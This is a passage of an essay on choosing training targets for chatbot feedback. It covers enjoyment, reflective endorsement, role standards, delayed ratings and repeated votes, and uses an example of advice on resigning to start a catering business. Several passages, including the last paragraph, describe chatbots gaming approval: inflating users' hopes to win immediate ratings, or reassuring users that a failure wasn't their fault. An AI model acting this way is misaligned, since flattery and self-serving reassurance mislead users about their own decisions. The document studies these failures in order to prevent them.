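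Training could aim at what people enjoy, which means judging a response by the experience it gives them rather than by whether they chose it. Enjoyment is an obvious target for a joke or a bedtime story. The strongest version of this view holds that only experience ultimately matters to someone, so good advice is valuable only if it makes somebody's life feel better. The usual objection is that people care about more than experience. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, and argued that they would have reason to refuse it because they want to do things, not only feel as if they had. Enjoyment is also hard to measure over time. A chatbot company can easily record how much a user enjoyed a minute of reading, but that rating won't reflect six months of money worries caused by the advice. Even someone who thinks that only experience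 matters should therefore oppose training on ratings of that minute alone.

Reflective endorsement is a person's approval of their own want or choice after informed thought. Aiming training at it corrects for impulse and ignorance while still relying on that person's values. If the user hasn't noticed that the savings will run out before the firm can pay a wage, they are making a mistake by their own standards, and pointing it out doesn't impose anyone else's. The danger is paternalism, because developers rarely observe the reflection and have to predict it. A prediction of what users would want if they thought carefully can easily become a statement of what the developer thinks they should want. Two people with the same values may also reach different conclusions after considering the same facts in a different order, in which case there is no single conclusion to predict.

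Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue against treating preferences as the target at all. They propose that developers align an AI system with the standards appropriate to its social role, and that the people it affects should agree on those standards. For example, an accountant who hears about the catering plan and doesn't mention the savings has done the job badly, even if the client leaves happy. Role standards also suit the feedback that paid annotators already give, since annotators make an evaluative judgement when they use written guidelines to assess advice for a stranger.

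The main difficulty is that a general-purpose chatbot has no fixed role. Within one conversation it may act as accountant, secretary and friend, and a friend may owe the user some encouragement that an accountant doesn't. A company could also write the standards to suit itself. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* contains draft text for one such role, describing the AI as a "thoughtful and caring advisor, not a decision-maker" that will often need to ask clarifying questions before giving advice. The author also warns against an AI that annoys people or pushes an agenda.

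A developer can choose different targets for different aspects of an answer. Users' enjoyment is a sensible guide to an answer's tone, but not to whether four months of savings are enough for someone who wants to resign. For that question, the developer can use role standards to determine what an adviser must mention and still leave the decision to the user.

### What developers say they aim at

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) aimed for models that are "useful, safe, and aligned with the needs of users and developers". "Needs" could refer to any of the four targets. On October 29, 2026, the company reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* attributes the change to the growing consequences of what models do.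 It argues that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's criticism of both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what somebody "really" wants. OpenAI says the model should instead consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think for longer. Its example is an angry email that the sender might later regret. The model can raise that possibility and help the user reflect, but it mustn't act as if the user had already reached the conclusion it predicts.

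For the user with the catering plan, this would mean basing the advice on what the user would want on reflection, by mentioning the savings and perhaps asking about possible clients. The model would then write the resignation letter if the user still wants it.

Other parts of the document come closer to the other targets. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), "care" includes following relevant social and professional norms, which is a role standard. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed most of its detailed rules on style and now lets style depend more on users' preferences. A model can therefore match its tone to what people like, even where it shouldn't do the same with its advice.

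Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, comes close to describing the problem of "wanting". Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because they get real value from the friendship and not because they feel compelled. The constitution accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code without wanting to learn how to write it. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, but both companies treat reflection as important.

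These are statements of intent, and KIberblick quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Mowshowitz complains that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the new examples, so they don't show a model what to do in difficult cases. A harder case would be a user who has thought about the risks and explicitly asks for encouragement. Training towards these aims also needs a signal that rises when a model meets them, and neither a thumbs-up nor a return visit records what a user would endorse on reflection.

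### Asking about enjoyment, continuing and benefit separately

The most direct remedy is to replace one general rating with several narrower questions. A developer could ask users how much they enjoyed the answer, which covers conscious enjoyment; how much they want to continue, which covers a felt urge or a cognitive desire; and how much they think the answer will help them, which calls for a judgement. None of these questions detects "wanting" that users don't notice. Detecting it would require a measure of effort.

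Developers who ask users only how engaging a model is can miss differences in how much users rely on it. In Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, people who discussed personal matters found their conversations about as engaging, averaged over the month, as people who debated policy did. They rated the conversations 4.3 points less helpful on a 100-point scale, but scored 8.6 points higher on reliance, which covered wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, acting on its advice and using its information. The gap in reliance grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Part of it comes from the topics, since a debate about policy rarely produces advice to act on.

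Suppose users with plans like the catering business give the two answers about resigning these average scores out of 100:

| Question | Encouraging answer | Cautious answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much did you enjoy reading this? | 82 | 48 |
| How much do you want to continue? | 70 | 40 |
| How much do you think this will help you? | 55 | 71 |

With equal weights, the encouraging answer wins by 69 to 53. If the developer ignores the wish to continue and gives expected benefit a weight of w and enjoyment a weight of 1 − w, the scores are:

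encouraging = 82 − 27w

cautious = 48 + 23w

These are equal when w is 0.68, so training favours the cautious answer only if expected benefit has more than 68 per cent of the weight. Asking the questions makes the choice of weight visible, whereas with a single thumbs-up each user applies a weighting that nobody knows. The developer still needs a view about the target to choose the weight.

Answers to the different questions may also overlap. People who rated foods for wanting and for liking gave almost the same scores to both, and users who enjoyed a model's response may expect more benefit from it because they enjoyed it. Asking each person only one question, selected at random, would stop people from making their answers match, but enjoyment could still affect their judgement of benefit. It would also take three times as many people to get the same number of answers to each question. Kirk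 and colleagues could ask several questions after every conversation because they paid their participants, but ordinary users would probably ignore most of the questions.

### Asking after the consequences

An immediate rating of advice is partly a forecast, and the advice can change the forecast. Suppose that, on the user's own scale, a catering business that survives is worth +10 and running out of money is worth −10. If the user resigns at the end of the month, the real chance of success is 30 per cent, but the encouraging answer persuades them that it is 70 per cent. Finding two regular clients first raises the real chance to 60 per cent, and the cautious answer leads the user to expect exactly that. If users rate advice by the result they expect, and later by the result they get, the average ratings are:

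| Answer | Chance the user expects | Real chance | Rating now | Average rating afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging | 70% | 30% | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = +4 | 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4 |
| Cautious | 60% | 60% | +2 | +2 |

Training on later ratings instead of immediate ones favours the cautious answer over the encouraging one. A chatbot can raise an immediate rating, but not a later one, just by making people more hopeful. Later feedback comes closer to reflective endorsement because the person has information they lacked when they read the answer, though they may not have thought about it carefully.

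Waiting for real outcomes takes time. A developer may have replaced the model before anyone knows whether the business survived, and the users who return to rate the advice may differ from those who don't. In *RLHS*, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues (2025) propose using an AI model to simulate a plausible outcome instead, which the evaluator sees before rating the advice. In their experiments, which included advice to shoppers, training on this feedback produced chatbots that served users' goals better than training on immediate feedback did. A study with human participants supported the result.

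Shopping is relatively easy to simulate, because a buyer soon discovers whether a product has the feature they wanted. To simulate what follows a resignation, a model would have to estimate how long new catering firms take to find clients and how this user would cope with debt. If those estimates were as optimistic as the encouraging answer, evaluators would see successful businesses and approve of the answer. A developer could check the simulator by waiting for real outcomes in a small sample of cases and comparing them with the simulated ones.

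Waiting a few weeks before collecting feedback can correct for novelty, as it would have in Kirk and colleagues' trial, but it won't show whether a business survives.

### Repeating questions and allowing people to abstain

Asking separate questions or asking later helps little if the person has no view to report. Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks for this. A developer can show someone the same item again on another day, reword it without changing its meaning, reverse the order of the answers, or use different items that involve the same value. Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, redesign the questions that produce constructed preferences, and repair tasks that people misunderstand. They would train on the preferences that pass the checks.

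The researchers also ran a small survey, in which about 13 per cent of annotators gave inconsistent scores to content that differed only in minor wording. They didn't design it as a controlled experiment, so it adds only modest evidence to the inconsistencies they found in existing datasets.

Consistency checks can't detect whether annotators interpret "helpful" differently, or whether an annotator is consistently swayed by a warm tone. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators about how they interpret the criteria, or comparing how different groups respond to the same items.

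Repeated questions become more informative when some people also have the option to abstain. Suppose 75 per cent of annotators vote for the encouraging answer about resigning. When the developer asks the same people again, 10 per cent switch. When it asks a similar group and allows abstentions, 20 per cent abstain. On Saravanan and colleagues' scale, with votes for the encouraging answer scored +1 and the others −1, the average vote μ is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The average product of each person's two votes is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, because matching votes multiply to +1 and differing votes to −1. Lasting disagreement, τ, is then:

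τ = average product − μ² = 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55

If the 20 per cent with no preference pick at random, half of them will switch on the second vote. That accounts for all the switching, so everyone else must have a firm preference. In the first vote, the people with no preference added 10 percentage points to each side. The 75 per cent majority therefore consists of 65 per cent who firmly prefer the encouraging answer and 10 per cent who picked at random. Only 15 per cent firmly prefer the cautious answer.

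Saravanan and colleagues use such figures to decide what the developer should do next. If many people have no preference, the developer should ask for more information or not train on the result. If most people have a preference but lasting disagreement is high, the model should adapt to different users. If most have a preference and lasting disagreement is low, the developer can treat the remaining variation as noise and average it out. In their simulation, which set both thresholds at 0.15, ordinary votes alone chose the right action little more often than chance. Repeats and abstentions together reliably identified all three situations.

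Under that rule, the 20 per cent who abstained would be enough for the developer to ask further questions about the two answers, despite the three-to-one majority.

Measuring this precisely for every question would be expensive. Saravanan and colleagues prove that about 15,300 ordinary votes, 3,800 repeated pairs and 240 responses that allow abstention are enough for a 95 per cent guarantee of the right action on one question, if its true values lie at least 0.2 from the thresholds. This bound is cautious, and in their simulation 512 ordinary votes per question and up to 64 responses of each additional kind were enough. But NVIDIA's open dataset has only three to five annotators per sample. A developer would have to study a small set of questions closely and assume that similar questions behave in the same way.

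Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend small sets of repeated items, and say that nobody knows the smallest investment that would meaningfully improve the data. Allowing abstention costs less than repetition because annotators can say directly that they have no preference. However, annotators who are paid the same either way may abstain to avoid a hard comparison.

### Combining comparisons with ratings

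Votes show which answer people prefer, but not whether they consider either one acceptable. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, add this information by treating a rating as a comparison with an imaginary answer that is neither good nor bad. If r₀ is the score of that imaginary answer, then in the simplest case, and with a suitable scale:

P(thumbs-up for A) = sigmoid(r(A) − r₀)

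If the encouraging answer scores 1.6 and the cautious one 0.5, people choose the encouraging answer 75 per cent of the time, whatever r₀ is. If r₀ is 0, 83 per cent of people give the encouraging answer a thumbs-up and 62 per cent give the cautious one a thumbs-up. If r₀ is 3, those figures fall to 20 and 8 per cent. People's choices between the two answers are the same in both cases, but in the second case the developer should look for a better answer instead of training towards the preferred one.

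Fageot and colleagues tested the method on 100 invented items with known scores. When every item mattered equally and ratings and comparisons cost the same, comparisons alone did slightly better than a mix of the two. Mixing helped when the best items mattered most and the researchers used cheap ratings to decide which items to compare. In one such simulation, where a comparison cost eight times as much as a rating, accuracy with the largest budget rose from about 0.6 with either kind alone to over 0.9 with both. Accuracy here is a correlation that gives most weight to the best items. Any split that gave each kind at least a tenth of the budget worked about equally well.

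Real costs may be even lower, because annotators spend most of their effort on reading. An annotator who has just compared two long answers can rate both quickly.

The method improves the estimate of a score but doesn't separate the states behind it. It assumes that votes and ratings both reflect one underlying quantity, so if users vote for better advice but give a thumbs-up out of gratitude, the model will blend advice quality with gratitude. A developer who wants to separate them should keep votes and ratings apart and examine the answers on which they disagree. Learning a score more efficiently also doesn't make it the right score to pursue, and Fageot and colleagues acknowledge that others could use their findings to make chatbots and social networks more addictive.

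### Writing principles instead of voting on cases

People who vote on individual answers are exposed to everything about them, including their charm. Developers can instead ask people what a chatbot should do in a type of situation, write down a principle, and have an AI model judge answers by it. Anthropic introduced a method of this kind, constitutional AI, in 2022. A principle might be that a chatbot should mention any serious financial risk it notices before helping someone resign. A person can consider that principle without having just read an answer that warmly praises their courage.

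This isolates an evaluative judgement about conduct, and it suits role standards best. It may also come closer to reflective endorsement than a vote does, if people consider how the rule would apply to themselves. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world about how models should behave. Respondents largely agreed with the company's Model Spec, and OpenAI revised some of the parts they disagreed with.

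People agree more easily on a principle than on a particular case. Most people would accept that a chatbot should be both supportive and honest, but the two answers about resigning differ in how they weigh support against honesty. Someone has to decide how the principle applies, and if an AI model decides, its biases enter the training signal. Some of those biases may come from a reward model built from human votes. Ghafouri and colleagues extend their doubts to the principles behind constitutional AI, since people can answer questions about rules without having a stable view of them.

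A developer can apply principles to millions of answers at little expense, and anyone can read the principles and object to them, which is impossible with the scores inside a reward model. The developer can also test a principle by its consequences. If users who received a warning about their savings are no better off and no happier with the advice a year later, the developer should reconsider the principle.

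### Whether reflective and delayed reports deserve more trust

People construct reflective and delayed reports too, and memory overweights the worst and most recent moments. Luck also affects these reports. In the example above, three in ten people who resign at the end of the month succeed, and they may praise advice that was reckless when they received it.

Luck largely averages out over many users, as it does in the table, but a bias that most people share doesn't. People tend to explain away disappointments, so someone whose business failed may sincerely say that resigning taught them a lot. If most people react this way, later ratings of bad advice will be too high. Ghafouri and colleagues see a more basic difficulty, which is that in many areas people have no preference until somebody asks. On that view, waiting or reflecting produces a new judgement rather than uncovering an existing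 one.

One constructed judgement can still be better informed than another. The user's second rating takes into account how long the savings lasted, a fact missing from the first, and this is a reason to give the second more weight on that point. But if the developer wants to know whether the answer was pleasant to read, the immediate report is better, because six months later the user will hardly remember.

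The same checks apply to reflective reports. A developer can ask for them twice, reword the question, or have one source argue for resigning and another for waiting, in random order. An endorsement that changes with the order depends on the presentation as well as the person's values. This check matters especially when the chatbot helps the user reflect, because the consequences it chooses to mention may influence the user's answer.

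Some consequences can be measured without introspection, such as whether the business is still trading and how much money is left. If the developer assigns the two kinds of answer at random, it can use these outcomes to measure the average effect of each. They can't replace the user's verdict, since a person may be poorer and still glad to have left the job.

Training can also exploit errors in immediate reports more easily than errors in delayed ones. A chatbot can win an immediate thumbs-up by pleasing the user for a minute, but six months after it gives bad advice, the user will usually have seen the results. A chatbot that talks to the user every day in the meantime could still win their approval by learning to reassure them that the failure wasn't its fault.
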